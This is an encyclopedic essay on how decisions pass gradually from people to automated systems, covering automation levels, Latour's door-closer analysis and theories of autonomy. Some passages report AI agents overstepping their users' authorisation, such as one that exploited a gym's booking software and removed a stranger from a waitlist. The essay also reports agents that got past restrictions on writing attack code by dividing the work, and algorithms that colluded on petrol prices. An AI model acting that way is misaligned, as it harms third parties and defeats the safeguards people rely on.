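# Gradual delegation of decisions from humans to automated systems and human autonomy

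## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

To delegate a decision is to let another person or a machine make it, carry it out or check it when one could have done so oneself. People have always delegated decisions to other people, as patients do to doctors, savers to financial advisers and ministers to civil servants. They have also delegated more and more to machines, mostly in small steps. A navigation app finds a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions with other software to reach a goal its user sets, can find flights, plan the itinerary and make the reservations. Researchers who examined hundreds of millions of interactions between July and October 2025 with the agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, found that users gave it mundane work such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account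 settings. The Indian Express noted that these users were early adopters, so they are a poor guide to what the wider public would delegate.

Some observers hold that delegating decisions to machines extends people's freedom, because it saves time and gives people access to expertise they lack. Others hold that each handover slightly reduces people's control over their own lives, their accountability for what happens, and their joint control over institutions. This disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what has passed from the person to the machine, because the word "delegation" covers very different arrangements.

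### Decisions, and handing them over

A decision determines which of several possible actions is taken. A shop manager makes one by ordering 40 crates of apples instead of 60. A machine "decides" when its output, rather than a person's choice, determines which action is taken. Used this way, the word does not imply that the machine has understanding or a will.

Under the very broad definition in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), A delegates to B when A needs or wants an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. This covers both "weak" delegation, where A simply counts on something B would do anyway, and "strict" delegation, where B knows that A relies on it and accepts the task. The definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also requires a transfer of authority and responsibility,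 which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. Whether a machine can carry any responsibility is disputed, so it is safer for a definition of delegation to leave that question open.

A person "could have kept" a decision if it was theirs to make, whether or not they would have made it well. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people often delegate because they lack the knowledge, skill or speed that a task requires. No driver, for example, can pump the brakes as fast as an anti-lock system does. Such people could still have kept the decisions about whether to have the task done at all, by whom and on what terms.

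Using a tool differs from delegating a decision, because the user settles every question and the tool adds only force, speed or precision. The line between the two is blurred. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat even an instruction like "if this happens, do that" as handing over some control, since the delegate has to check the condition. A delegate told to "order apples when fewer than ten crates remain" only has to check the number of crates, while one told to "order apples when we need them" also has to decide what counts as needing them.

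In principle, a person who takes advice from a machine still makes the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with handing an entire task to an agent, which may then plan and act on the user's behalf. But a person can have the final say and hardly use it, so *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes advice from delegation by what the person does with the answer. Asking a chatbot for background information is not necessarily delegation, but acting on its recommendation with little checking, comparison or thought may be. Two people can therefore ask the same question and only one of them delegates. The clearest case is deference, which means adopting a machine's answer as one's own without assessing it. AI suggestions can also influence what people write and the opinions they express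 even when they retain final approval, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Nobody yet knows how often consultation turns into deference. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most of the studies they draw on measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, not what people do when something is at stake.

Replacement differs from delegation in who hands over the task. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, offer a similar definition that allows for a partial takeover. Neither definition mentions a person who delegates. If a supermarket chain installs ordering software and tells its shop managers to stop ordering, the chain has delegated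 the task, but the managers have simply lost it and cannot take it back. Delegation can still feel like replacement. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, argued with colleagues in 2021 that people may experience handing a task to AI as either empowerment or replacement, The Indian Express reports.

### Carrying out, means, ends and checking

A delegator can hand over part of a decision and keep the rest. In the narrowest form, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely and the delegate only executes it. In open delegation, the delegator specifies a result and the delegate also chooses how to achieve it. They argue that open delegation is often unavoidable because the delegator does not know the local circumstances in which the delegate will have to act.

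A person who chooses a goal and leaves the means to a machine may also delegate judgements about what the goal justifies. An Australian man asked an AI agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list, none of which he had authorised. The man had chosen the goal, but he had left the agent to decide whether a place in the class justified pushing somebody else out, which most people would want to decide for themselves.

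A person's ends are their aims and how they rank those aims when they conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, counts strategic goal-setting and ranking competing values as value-laden matters, alongside major life decisions. It distinguishes users who ask what to do from users who want help thinking a choice through, and it typically requires a user to hand over such decisions three or more times in one conversation before it counts this as a pattern. Whether something is an end or a means depends on how it is described. For example, full shelves are an end for the person who orders the apples, but a means for the owner who wants a profit. A workable rule is to count as ends whatever the delegator would use to judge whether the job went well.

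A delegate may also start choosing goals because it is trying to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe "hyper-critical help", in which the delegate serves interests the client had not considered, and so neither performs the action the client asked for nor fully achieves the result.

Checking, finally, means finding out whether the action took place and had the intended effect. The delegator can do this, give the task to a third party, let the delegate check its own work, or leave the work unchecked. The amount of work checking takes depends heavily on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which can be checked automatically, with open-ended research, where oversight takes a lot of work and the delegator has to rely much more on trust.

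Ordinary users seem to make similar distinctions. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI, asking each about nine tasks from different areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than those involving mental or physical health. Many said, in their own words, that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined tasks, and people may behave differently when an agent is readily available. Still, the responses are evidence against treating delegation as a single quantity.

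### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers had to divide decisions between people and computers long before chatbots existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people, with a computer's help, remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The report introduced a scale with ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the later version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

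| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
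| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

From levels 2 to 4, the human still chooses, but from fewer and fewer options. A manager who does nothing has refused the computer's proposal at level 5 but consented to it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts in every case, and the levels differ mostly in how much the human is told. The ladder therefore combines choosing, acting and reporting in a single scale.

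Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this by assigning a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a system whose levels differ widely. REsCUE supports executive coaches by tracking a client's nonverbal behaviour and picking out what is unusual. It works at level 10 on acquiring and analysing information, since it does both without the coach. It works at level 1 on selection and implementation, because the coach has to interpret the cue and decide what to do, such as whether to ask another question. A cockpit alarm that calls out "pull up!" is at level 4 on selection, because it suggests one action and leaves the flying to the pilot. A lift has roughly the opposite profile to REsCUE, since the passenger chooses the floor and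 the machine does all the moving. Averaging REsCUE's four levels would be misleading, because the result, 5.5, falls between acting on approval and acting unless vetoed, and REsCUE never acts.

The model assumes that the goal is already set, so none of its four functions involves choosing one. This assumption suits an underwater vehicle better than a chatbot that people ask for advice on how to live.

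Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a broader objection, that a single ladder wrongly suggests more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes and urges designers to aim high on both. He also quotes Sheridan's surprise, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the published levels. A lift, for example, is highly automatic, yet its passengers go where they want. The two axes are not fully independent, however. When a machine chooses among options that matter to the delegator and no person can intervene, human control over that decision has fallen, however well the display is designed.

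Ladders are still used despite the criticism. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these roles to classify the agents that organisations build for themselves, and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" for how far an agent acts without human instruction or approval. This is better called system independence, to distinguish it from the autonomy of persons. They treat it as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little independence if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that runs calculations in the background without supervision has a lot.

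### What "gradual" measures

Delegation grows gradually when each step is too small to make people reconsider how much they delegate overall. Sometimes people do little to take these steps themselves. Puntoni, for example, expects consumers to learn to delegate more and more as new automated features appear in products they already use.

Delegation can grow on four measures: scope, level, review and reversal. Scope is the range of decisions that the machine settles. Trust that is good enough for one decision may not be good enough for all. As *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes, people sensibly use a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay, but being willing to delegate every possible decision to the same agent requires total trust in its beliefs if its values match theirs, and near-perfect alignment if they don't. Level is the point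 on the ten-step scale. Review is the share of decisions that a person examines, and whether they do so before or after the machine acts. Reversal is how hard it is to undo a single action (easy for a draft email, hard for a financial trade) and to take back the task itself.

The manager of a hypothetical shop places 200 stock orders a week. At first she writes them all herself. Then she buys software that drafts them, and she reviews every draft before it goes out. Some months later she reviews only the 20 largest and lets the rest go out unreviewed, with a weekly list of what was sent. Next she lets all 200 go out unreviewed and afterwards checks 5 that she picks at random from the list. Finally she cancels the list and checks none.

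| What she reviews | Scope: orders the software settles alone | Level | Review | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0 | 5 | 100%, before dispatch | She rejects a draft at no cost |
| The 20 largest | 180 | 5 for the 20, 7 for the rest | 10%, before dispatch | She has to cancel small orders with suppliers |
| A sample of 5 | 200 | 7 | 2.5%, after dispatch | She has to cancel large orders too |
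| None | 200 | 8 | 0% | She first has to learn that something is wrong |

When she goes from reviewing 200 orders to reviewing 20, all four measures change at once. When she switches to a sample of 5, the scope grows by only 20 orders, but they are the largest, and her review can no longer stop an order before it goes out. At the last step, she stops checking without handing that work to anyone else. The scope stays the same, and the orders may go out just as they did the week before.

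Suppose that 4 of the 200 orders contain a mistake each week, scattered at random, and that she spots every mistake she looks at. If she reviews every order, she catches all 4. If she reviews only the 20 largest orders, she catches, on average, 2 mistakes every five weeks. If she reviews only the sample of 5, she catches at least one mistake in about one week out of ten.

She may still have chosen well. At two minutes an order, full review took 400 minutes a week and the sample takes 10. If the usual mistake is a few crates of apples too many, six and a half hours with her staff and customers may be worth far more to her than catching it. Going back gets harder, though, even if the change is not visible in any single step. In the first month she could have returned to writing orders the following Monday, but after two years she would have to find those hours again and relearn which suppliers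 run late.

The software must also strike some balance between spoiled fruit and empty shelves. While she reviewed every order, she could correct that balance whenever she disliked the result. Once she stops reviewing orders, a setting in the software determines the shop's policy on waste, even though she never decided to delegate that policy.

Decisions about apples matter little, but the same measures apply to a programmer who approves fewer and fewer of a coding agent's actions, or to a public office that lets software settle claims. Whether such a sequence sacrifices anything important depends largely on what happens to personal autonomy and moral responsibility. A person has personal autonomy when they govern their own life by their own reasons and values. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. This differs from legal liability,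 which is the duty to pay or to undergo punishment. The manager may have kept both autonomy and responsibility if the software serves ends that she still holds and would still defend. Or she may be answering for a shop that she no longer really runs. As people and institutions hand over more decisions, and do so faster, do the small steps leave them freer to live and govern as they choose, or do they together reduce personal autonomy, responsibility and collective control?

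## Latour's account of artefacts as delegates

People delegated work to objects long before they had software, and the French sociologist Bruno Latour thought his colleagues had overlooked how much. Latour (1992), in *Where are the missing masses?*, argues that social ties and moral rules are too weak to explain why people behave as well as they do, and that sociologists could explain the rest by studying seat belts, locks and door-closers. These objects are the "missing masses" of the title, which alludes to physicists' search for missing matter in the universe. The essay belongs to actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that describes people and things in the same terms, according to the difference each makes to a course of action. If Latour is right, people have never governed their lives without help from things, and delegating to an AI system continues an old practice. It is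 less clear how far his argument applies to an AI system that, unlike a door-closer, can choose how to do its job.

### From the seat belt to the door-closer

Latour first describes trying to drive without his seat belt. A light flashes, an alarm sounds, and after 20 seconds he gives in. He then imagines a contest between drivers and engineers. The engineers connect the belt to the ignition so that the car won't start until he buckles up, and he has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers respond with a belt that straps him in when he closes the door, which he can escape only by driving with the door open. The alarm left the driver a choice, though an unpleasant one. The automatic belt removes almost all of that choice, although a policeman at the roadside would see a belted driver in both cases. Latour asks whether the morality lies in the driver or in the car, and answers that he,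 the car, the engineers and the police together make him behave morally.

Most of the essay concerns a door in Paris, at a building that housed a group of historians of science. A hinged door lets people through a wall without leaving a hole that admits cold, noise and rats. To find out how much the hinge contributes, Latour proposes imagining that it is absent and listing what people or other devices would have to do instead. Without hinges, he suggests, visitors would have to break through the wall and rebuild it behind them. He measures the hinge's work by the difference between that effort and the gentle push needed to open a hinged door.

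Latour calls this conversion of a large effort into a small one "delegation", and uses "translation" to mean the same thing. "Translation" is helpful because a task usually changes form when it passes from a person to a thing. For example, Latour used to shout at his small son not to sit in the middle of the back seat, and would hold him back with an arm when braking. Then he bought a padded steel bar for 200 francs and fitted it between the front headrests. The bar replaced both the shouting and the arm, and because it blocks the boy's way, it doesn't depend on him understanding and obeying an order.

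Latour's sense of delegation is much wider than handing over a decision one could have kept, since a hinge makes no decisions. It also includes the many delegations a person relies on that someone else made. Latour credits the carpenter, not the visitor, with delegating work to the hinge, and remarks that he himself never has to think about it.

The test depends on guessing what would happen in a world without the device, a weakness Latour concedes in a note that credits the sociologist Harry Collins. If people without hinges would hang up a heavy curtain instead of demolishing walls, the hinge seems to do far less. Latour therefore prefers evidence from occasions when people put a device's work into words, such as user manuals, training sessions and market research. He imagines the alternative when he can find no such evidence.

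Hinges let people close a door but don't ensure that they do. The historians could try to train every visitor, or they could hire a porter. Hiring a porter reduces the number of people to discipline from hundreds to one, but his wages use up the money for books and coffee, and he may still leave his post after two months of reliable service. Latour draws a distinction between the hinge and the porter that matters for every later kind of delegate. Delegating to a hinge takes effort mainly at installation, after which somebody only has to oil it, whereas delegating to a porter takes continuous effort, because the employer has to keep securing his cooperation and can't clearly separate training him from keeping him at work.

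A powerful spring costs less than a porter, but it slams the door. Regular visitors learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front, but strangers get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on its users "prescription", a term he takes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich. The spring takes over the porter's task but gives visitors the new task of dodging the door. In Latour's view, the cruder the device, the more skilful its users need to be.

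A hydraulic closer requires less agility. Its piston stores energy from each person who opens the door, then releases it slowly, so the door shuts without hitting anyone. But supplying that energy takes some strength, and Latour's young nephews and his grandmother could not get through such a door unaided. It also obstructs furniture removers and people carrying packages, who, he notes, tend to come from the working and lower middle classes. The closer therefore discriminates between users, even if nobody who designed or bought it meant to exclude anyone, and strong visitors with free hands may never notice.

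Latour describes a door-closer that broke one February. Somebody put up a notice saying that the "groom", a French trade name for the device, was on strike and begging people for God's sake to keep the door closed, but it was open when Latour passed. A one-off delegation lasts only as long as the device works, and the task then returns to people who may no longer think of it as theirs.

### Scripts, and the people who depart from them

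Designers have to imagine who will use an object and how, and they build what they imagine into the object. Akrich calls the result a "script" or "scenario", in a passage that *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"* reproduces. Prescription is what the script requires of the user. The script of the hydraulic door closer, for instance, is written for a fairly strong adult with a free hand, not for a child.

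People don't always follow the script built into a device. A salesman can keep a door open with his foot, and a driver can get a mechanic to disable a device in the car. Latour calls such moves "antiprograms", and he sees complicated devices as accumulated responses to them. His best example is a key from Berlin, where tenants kept forgetting to lock the front door of their building. The key has a bit at both ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant can't pull the key back out. She has to push it through the lock to the other side, and she can retrieve it only by locking the door behind her. The key relies on her wanting it back, rather than on her consideration for the neighbours, as a sign would have done. Even this fails if a tenant turns the lock while the door is open, because the bolt then stops the door from closing and anyone can walk in.

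Schulz-Schaeffer contrasts scripts with "affordances", a term from design studies for the lasting features of an object that suit it to particular uses. Scripts lack this permanence because their effect depends on whether users and artefacts comply with the roles assigned to them.

Some devices also work only because of people who are elsewhere. Latour cites a 1988 newspaper report about cardboard police officers at speeding black spots near Copenhagen, which cut speeding by a third. The Danish police planned to replace them with real officers from time to time. Drivers presumably slowed down because they thought the cardboard might be a real officer, or knew that a real one could be there the next week, so the effect depended partly on the police force.

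### Treating people and things alike

Latour concludes from these cases that analysts should describe people and things in the same vocabulary, without deciding in advance which of them can do what. Actor-network theorists call this the principle of symmetry, and they call anything that makes a difference, whether a porter or a piston, an "actant". Latour says in his notes that he does not assign any ability permanently to humans or to things, but follows how abilities are distributed in a particular case. The principle therefore does not require a hinge to have wishes, although Latour's jokes about rude springs and well-trained pistons make it easy to think that it does.

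Drivers keep to the law with help from alarms, road humps and traffic lights. If autonomy meant managing without such help, nobody would ever have had it, so depending on a device doesn't by itself show that a person has lost autonomy. The seat-belt alarm even gives some support to the view that delegation extends freedom. Latour accepted the law when he got his licence, and on a bad morning the alarm made him follow a rule he accepted on better ones. But it would also have sounded if he had thought hard about the law and rejected it. Whether the alarm supports or overrides a driver's self-government depends on the driver's reasons, which have no effect on the alarm.

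Latour also holds that morality is partly built into equipment, and that the total amount of it grows with the number of devices. This is plausible if morality means conduct, since automatic seat belts do lead to more drivers wearing belts, but much less plausible if it means doing the right thing for the right reason. Latour himself describes the Berlin key as replacing a plan that relied on morality with one that relies on "dire necessity", which suggests that a tenant who locks the door to get her key back deserves no praise for it. A device can produce the right behaviour without the right motive, which is enough if the aim is to keep burglars out.

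### Can a thing act without intentions?

Other sociologists objected quickly. Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, defended the older practice of reserving agency for human beings. Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, reconstructs their argument as a dilemma. A sociologist who wants to include the powers of things can study how scientists and engineers describe those powers, but people produce those descriptions, so the sociologist is still studying people. Alternatively, the sociologist can try to say what the things really do, but scientists and engineers have the instruments and training for that, so the sociologist can only defer to them. In the case of the door, a sociologist who studies how visitors understand the closer is studying the visitors, and an engineer already knows more about pistons than Latour does.

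In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) replied that their programme was the only way out of a quandary that Collins and Yearley had created for themselves. As Pickering understands it, the reply relies on semiotics, the study of signs and texts. A character in a story can change from a person into a thing and back, and the analyst can follow the changes without deciding what the character really is. Pickering finds this ingenious but unsatisfying. He objects that it retreats from real machines to texts about machines, when the approach was attractive because it took real machines seriously.

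According to Pickering, most critics' main objection concerns intention, and he agrees with them that people act with intentions while microbes and machine tools do not. He therefore keeps the idea that things contribute to what happens but gives up exact symmetry between people and things. In his account, people pursue plans, materials resist in ways nobody can predict exactly, and people adjust their methods and sometimes their aims. His example is an early syphilis test that at first came out positive in barely 15–20% of confirmed cases and became useful only after researchers had spent a long time tuning the procedure. The door story fits this pattern well. The porter was unreliable and the spring slammed the door, so people tried a piston, and throughout only the people wanted the door closed.

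Intentions matter because of what people expect from someone who has them. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues point out that we explain a woman opening a window by her purpose, such as airing the room, but explain a window blowing open by pointing to the wind. They also report Latour's view that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants must share the responsibility. Fritz and colleagues would themselves reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings. They observe that nobody calls an avalanche a moral agent, even when it does terrible damage, and that engineers can switch off or reprogram a harmful computer system without calling it one either.

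This seems right about answering for an action. A spring can break a visitor's nose, but it can't explain itself, apologise or decide to close the door more gently. The spring still belongs in the description, because nobody could explain the broken nose without it. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers an alternative vocabulary in which an artefact can affect what is right or wrong about an outcome without being an agent. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whose model Fritz and colleagues discuss, keeps the word "agency" but separates the causal agency of things from the intentional agency of people. In her model, a user, a designer and a program can bring something about together, but only the two people can be responsible for it. Fritz and colleagues consider this almost accurate, but think that using one word for such different contributions invites confusion.

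### Mediation and unintended effects

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek draws on Latour to give a more ambitious reply. He argues that technology mediates between people and the world by shaping what they perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering results. If devices influence the perceptions from which people form their intentions, then critics cannot treat intentions as purely human and contrast them with what things contribute. Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and technology.

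Fritz and colleagues apply this to a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two all-women's colleges, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. On Verbeek's account, the ratings of such a program affect how a recruiter sees the applicants and therefore whom the recruiter hires. Fritz and colleagues accept this description but object that Verbeek's conclusion is circular. If freedom and intention emerge only from the mixture of people and machines, responsibility can't be attributed to any individual, even though Verbeek wants to hold designers responsible.

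One can accept that artefacts mediate decisions and still reject the conclusion. A recruiter who has seen a low rating may find it hard to read the résumé with an open mind, but can still read it, compare it with others and ask why the rating is low. The rating influences the recruiter's judgement but replaces it only if the recruiter lets it.

Mediation also creates a problem of side effects. In *Technological delegation*, Waelbers (2009) argues that because technologies alter people's original aims, the outcomes often differ from what anyone intended or foresaw, and that traditional models of moral responsibility are poorly suited to such outcomes. The problem is worst when a delegation affects people far away or long afterwards. Waelbers gives the example of a one-way railway bridge that can take only one train every five minutes, which is no longer enough. The railway can hardly replace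 the bridge, because trains could not run during the long rebuilding.

Waelbers proposes a model of responsibility based on people's social roles, which can include a duty to look out for side effects. A bridge engineer, for example, can be asked whether they considered how traffic might grow, even though they never intended to cause delays. This partly answers the objection that symmetry excuses people too easily, because designers and buyers are expected to anticipate a device's influence. The model answers the objection less well for effects that a careful engineer could not have anticipated.

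### Who can remove the device

Another complaint is that describing everything as a network can hide who holds power. A description of the Paris door might list the hinge, the piston, the historians and the grandmother without mentioning who had the authority to choose the closer. Latour's partial defence is that power is something to explain, and that equipment often explains it. He cites Archimedes, whose levers and war machines let a few defenders of Syracuse hold off a much larger force. He also notices which people the closer keeps out. But he dismisses the "social context" of machines as something sociologists are not equipped to grasp, so he has little to say about who gets to install which machines.

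Latour's own examples show that two people can face equally strict prescriptions and differ greatly in their ability to get rid of them. He could pay a mechanic to disconnect the sensor in his car. His grandmother could not have had the door closer removed from a public building, and a Berlin tenant can't change the lock on a door she shares with the neighbours. To show who is in control, a description of a delegation has to include who can install, change and remove the device, as well as what it does.

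Some researchers who use actor-network theory do pay attention to this. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, apply the theory to healthcare and note that a few global technology companies control much of the data and infrastructure. They stress that particular people and organisations, never the AI itself, authorise its use. They also warn that presenting AI as superior and impartial draws attention away from social problems, such as the shortage of therapists that made the technology look attractive. Researchers can therefore ask about power while using the theory, but its vocabulary does little to prompt them to.

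### A delegate that chooses its own means

Latour's test compares doing a task with an artefact and doing it without one. That is enough for a door-closer, because the task is known and the device has only one way of doing it. The test is misleading for the AI agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to help its user, because that agent could choose among many ways to pursue its goal. Without the agent, the user would have had to check the website repeatedly and perhaps telephone the gym, so by Latour's test the agent saved him some tedious effort. This leaves out the fact that the agent did something he might never have done himself. When an agent chooses its means, one also has to compare the actions it took with those the delegator would have been willing to take.

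Latour's contrast between the hinge and the porter holds up better. He held that things need effort only when they are installed, whereas people need it continuously. An AI agent is a thing, but delegating to it resembles employing the porter, because a month of good behaviour does not establish what it will do in a new situation. If its developers keep updating it, the line between training and operation also blurs, as Latour said it did for the porter. The porter's employer could at least ask him where he had been and expect him to care about keeping his job, but someone who delegates to an agent cannot hold it to account.

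Discrimination between users also carries over, but is harder to see. Anyone standing near the Paris door could watch a child fail to open it. An applicant whom Amazon's program marked down would have had no way of knowing, and a recruiter who saw only the rating might not have known either. Fritz and colleagues add that a large neural network has so many connections that its behaviour is practically impossible to understand in full, even for engineers who can inspect every one. An observer therefore has to infer much of a learning system's script from what it does to many different people, whereas a door-closer's script could be read from its parts.

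Kropp and Renner examine a delegate that falls somewhere between a door-closer and an agent. Their case is Noah, a boy whose sensible handwashing at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic turned into a compulsion. They constructed the case from observations in two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy, so it illustrates the theory but does not show whether the treatment works. Noah is offered a wristband that measures his heart rate variability and how well his skin conducts electricity. When the readings suggest rising stress, it gently nudges him to use the techniques he has learned in therapy. This nudge is a prescription in Latour's sense, but an unusual one, because it is meant to help Noah recover control over his own behaviour and stop needing the device, whereas a door-closer is not meant to teach visitors to close the door themselves.

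Kropp and Renner analyse the wristband using a distinction from Latour's later work between intermediaries and mediators. An intermediary passes on its input unchanged, so anyone who knows the input knows the output, while a mediator changes what it receives. A wristband that signals whenever a reading crosses a fixed line is close to an intermediary. One that adjusts the line as it gathers data is a mediator, because it affects what counts as stress. If it does this badly, Noah and his therapists may get a false picture of his condition, and in the long run such devices could even change which behaviour therapists regard as compulsive. People can also respond to the signals in unplanned ways. Noah's family might use them to work out which situations upset him and then avoid those situations, which his therapists would consider a setback because avoidance feeds the anxiety.

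Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for what Noah, the wristband and the therapists do together, but they deny that people can readily delegate responsibility to the AI. One reason they give is that humans can deliberately change technology, whereas technology can't change itself. That fits poorly with a wristband that adjusts its own thresholds. Their better reasons are that some person or organisation decided to use the device, and that the device can't detect its own malfunctions, so somebody has to watch for them.

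In his notes, Latour also mentions relations among things. When the door closer in Paris failed, its piston still worked but its spring did not. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) extends this line of thought to AI agents that interact with one another without a person in between, and argues that criminologists should explain the harm such agents do by looking at the whole network, since the intentions of individual programmers may explain very little of it. Campedelli defines an agent by whether it interacts with its surroundings, operates independently and adapts. This definition avoids the dispute about intention and does not attribute minds to machines, but it leaves open who should answer for the harm.

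In one experiment that Campedelli cites, AI agents with different specialisms got round safety restrictions on writing code to attack computer systems by dividing up the work and delegating the parts to one another. No agent could have completed the task alone. Checking each agent separately would therefore not have been enough to detect the problem, although checking each part of the door-closer was enough to find the faulty spring.

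Campedelli's examples from outside the laboratory are older and involve simpler software. In Germany's petrol market, pricing algorithms independently learned to keep prices high together. Each seller had delegated the setting of its own prices, but none needed to have delegated a decision to collude. Latour's test is useful here if we ask what people would have had to do without the algorithms, as well as how much effort it would have taken. The sellers would have had to contact one another and agree on a price, so somebody would have had to decide to break the law.

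## When delegating a decision reduces personal autonomy

A petrol seller that lets an algorithm set its prices loses little if profits rise, because it sets prices only to make a profit. But people often care who makes a decision as well as how it turns out. Someone who happily lets software choose their route to work might refuse to let it choose whom they marry, even if it had an excellent record of matching couples.

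Such a person may be protecting their autonomy, but philosophers disagree about what makes someone's reasons and values their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) excludes reasons and values that result from manipulation. It also distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns whether anything prevents people from acting on their desires and, on some views, whether they have the means to do so. A machine that writes, books and buys things usually makes its users freer in this sense, because it gives them more power to get what they want. They may still lose autonomy if those wants, or the choices made to satisfy them, are no longer their own.

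### Accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. If she smokes because of the craving, she acts on a desire she rejects, and in Frankfurt's view she has not governed herself. She is autonomous when she wants to be moved by the desire that does move her, and identifies with it wholeheartedly. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and that the process of identification must itself meet certain constraints. On Frankfurt's account, a runner who lets an app plan her training can be fully autonomous, as long as she wants to be someone who follows its plan.

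Critics have asked what "identifying" with a desire involves. If it only means acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, an addict can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, then people who act on impatience they dislike are not autonomous, although the impatience is plainly theirs. There is also a risk of infinite regress, because manipulation can produce desires about desires too, and these would then need endorsement from a still higher level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later replied that people need only be satisfied with their motives, without restlessness or resistance. This stops the regress but allows manipulated people to count as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a standard counterexample in which a hypnotist implants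 both a desire and its endorsement. By the same reasoning, people who come to enjoy obeying a product could pass Frankfurt's test even if a company designed the product to have that effect.

John Christman argues that autonomy depends partly on how a person's desires developed. He requires competence, which includes abilities such as critical reflection, and authenticity. A desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. Feeling alienated means judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion, as someone would presumably do with a desire implanted by a hypnotist. A woman who has an AI assistant write all her emails could apply this test by recalling how the habit began. She may remember choosing to delegate because email bored her, or she may realise that she started when a button appeared in her email program and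 has felt uneasy about pressing it ever since.

Paul Benson objected to an earlier version of this test, which asked whether the person would have resisted the desire as it developed. He describes a successful, popular student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on it. The idea is so ingrained that she probably would not have resisted it even if she had noticed herself absorbing it. The later test may have the same problem, since she would judge her history by standards she acquired through it.

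Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy partly because the traditional ideal resembled a self-made man who needs nobody. On these accounts, people learn to govern themselves through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and oppression can damage their ability to do so. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar distinguish procedural theories, in which autonomy depends only on how someone forms a preference, from substantive theories, which also restrict what an autonomous person can prefer or require attitudes such as self-respect. Marina Oshana includes outside conditions in her definition of autonomy. In her view, autonomous people have actual power over the choices that shape their lives, so two people with identical thoughts can differ in autonomy if only one is able to leave their situation.

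If nobody becomes autonomous alone, as relational accounts hold, then relying on a machine doesn't in itself reduce autonomy. But on these accounts it also matters whether the user can stop relying on the machine, and whether relying on it weakens the abilities and self-trust that people need to govern themselves.

### One choice and a whole life

Autonomy can concern a single choice or a whole life. An addicted smoker may be an autonomous person in general and still be unable to control this habit. Diana Meyers distinguishes "local" autonomy, the capacity to decide in particular situations, from "programmatic" autonomy, the capacity to decide major questions, such as whether to become a mother or dedicate oneself to a career. She argues that girls raised to prize marriage over a career may reason well about particular choices yet never seriously consider many of the lives they could lead.

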